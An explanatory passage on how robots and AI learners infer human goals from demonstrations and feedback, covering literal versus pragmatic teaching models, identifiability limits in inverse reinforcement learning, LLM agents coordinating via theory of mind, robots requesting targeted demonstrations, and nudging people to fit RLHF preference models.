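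Inferring a speaker's horizon worked well in the mushroom game, but inferring someone's level from a demonstration can be slow. Suppose the robot watches a person in gardens where it already knows that grass is allowed. A literal walker crosses the grass half the time and a communicative one three quarters of the time. Starting from even odds, the robot would typically need about 20 walks to become 95 per cent sure which kind of walker it was watching.

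Without such practice gardens, the robot has to learn the person's level and their wishes from the same behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes earlier proofs by Armstrong and Mindermann that this can fail badly if the learner considers every possible model of a person and prefers simple explanations. For example, someone who keeps to the pavement may like pavement, or may hate it and always do the opposite of what they want. A robot that considers only S0 and S1 avoids conclusions like the second, because both models assume that people generally act on their wishes, but it can still be wrong if the person fits neither model.

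The uncertain observer described earlier doesn't have to decide whether the person is teaching. It gives a probability of 0.73 that grass is forbidden, so it asks when a question loses it 5 points and acts without asking when a question loses it 6. Both choices are the better ones on average. But the observer chooses well only if its estimate of how many people teach is about right. Milli and Dragan's mixture model used a form of this approach, and it didn't help with real walks.

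In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show the danger of committing to one level too soon. They had two language-model agents choose A or B at the same time for 15 rounds, with 5 points for each round in which their choices differed. If both agents reason one step about the other, each predicts that the other will switch after a failed round, so both repeat their choices and score nothing. If only one of them reasons about the other, they score the full 75 points.

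The researchers then built agents that estimate a partner's depth from how well each level predicts the partner's choices. One version acts on the level that has predicted best so far. The other gives every level a weight and picks one with probability proportional to its weight. Both did well with partners whose level was fixed, scoring at least 70. In games between two agents of the same version, the first version scored 0 and the second scored about 68 when the agents could see only the previous round. Mismatched levels also mattered less when there were three options and the language models chose more randomly.

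These agents had an advantage over a learner who watches demonstrations, because after every round they saw what their partner had actually chosen. A robot that guesses someone's goal often doesn't find out whether it was right.

A robot can also reduce its doubt about what the person is doing by asking for a lesson. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, use the example of carrying a coffee cup across a table with a laptop on it. Someone demonstrating the task might concentrate on keeping the cup upright and pass the laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or just wasn't thinking about it. In their method, the robot looks for features that vary unusually widely between demonstrations, says which one it is unsure about, and asks for more demonstrations with that feature in mind.

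The researchers tested the request with 12 people and a real robot arm. When the robot named the neglected feature, its score rose by 0.021, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with the fixed set of demonstrations it started from. The score fell by 0.018 when the robot only asked for more demonstrations, and by 0.016 when it first showed what it had learned so far. Most of the benefit seems to have come from what the request allowed the robot to assume. After naming the laptop, it could give extra weight to how people treated the laptop in the new demonstrations. Without that weighting, the same demonstrations lowered the score by 0.017. When the researchers applied the weighting to all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant.

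The requests changed how people taught. People reported concentrating on the named feature, and their teaching varied more on the others. They didn't find the task any easier, though, and only five of the 12 preferred this kind of request. In the study, the robot always named the right feature, which it wouldn't always do by itself.

Designers can also encourage people to behave as the learner's model assumes. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this with people who compared two short routes taken by a simulated vehicle. The vehicle gained points for collecting coins and reaching a goal, and lost points for moving. People could prefer the route that had earned more points so far or the one that showed better decisions, and a learning program has to assume one of these.

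The researchers tried showing people the relevant calculation, training them to use one standard, and rewording the question. Each method brought people's answers closer to at least one of the assumed models without changing what they were supposed to value. Training worked well on the original task, but in a follow-up people didn't apply it to a new task, possibly because they were tired. The study concerns comparisons, so it doesn't show that similar help would make people better demonstrators.

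Milli and Dragan suggest making robots easier to teach, and think simpler robots may be better for this reason. Someone teaching a literal robot only has to consider how their actions look at face value. To find the best lesson for a pragmatic robot, they would have to reason like S2, which very few speakers seem to do in reference games.
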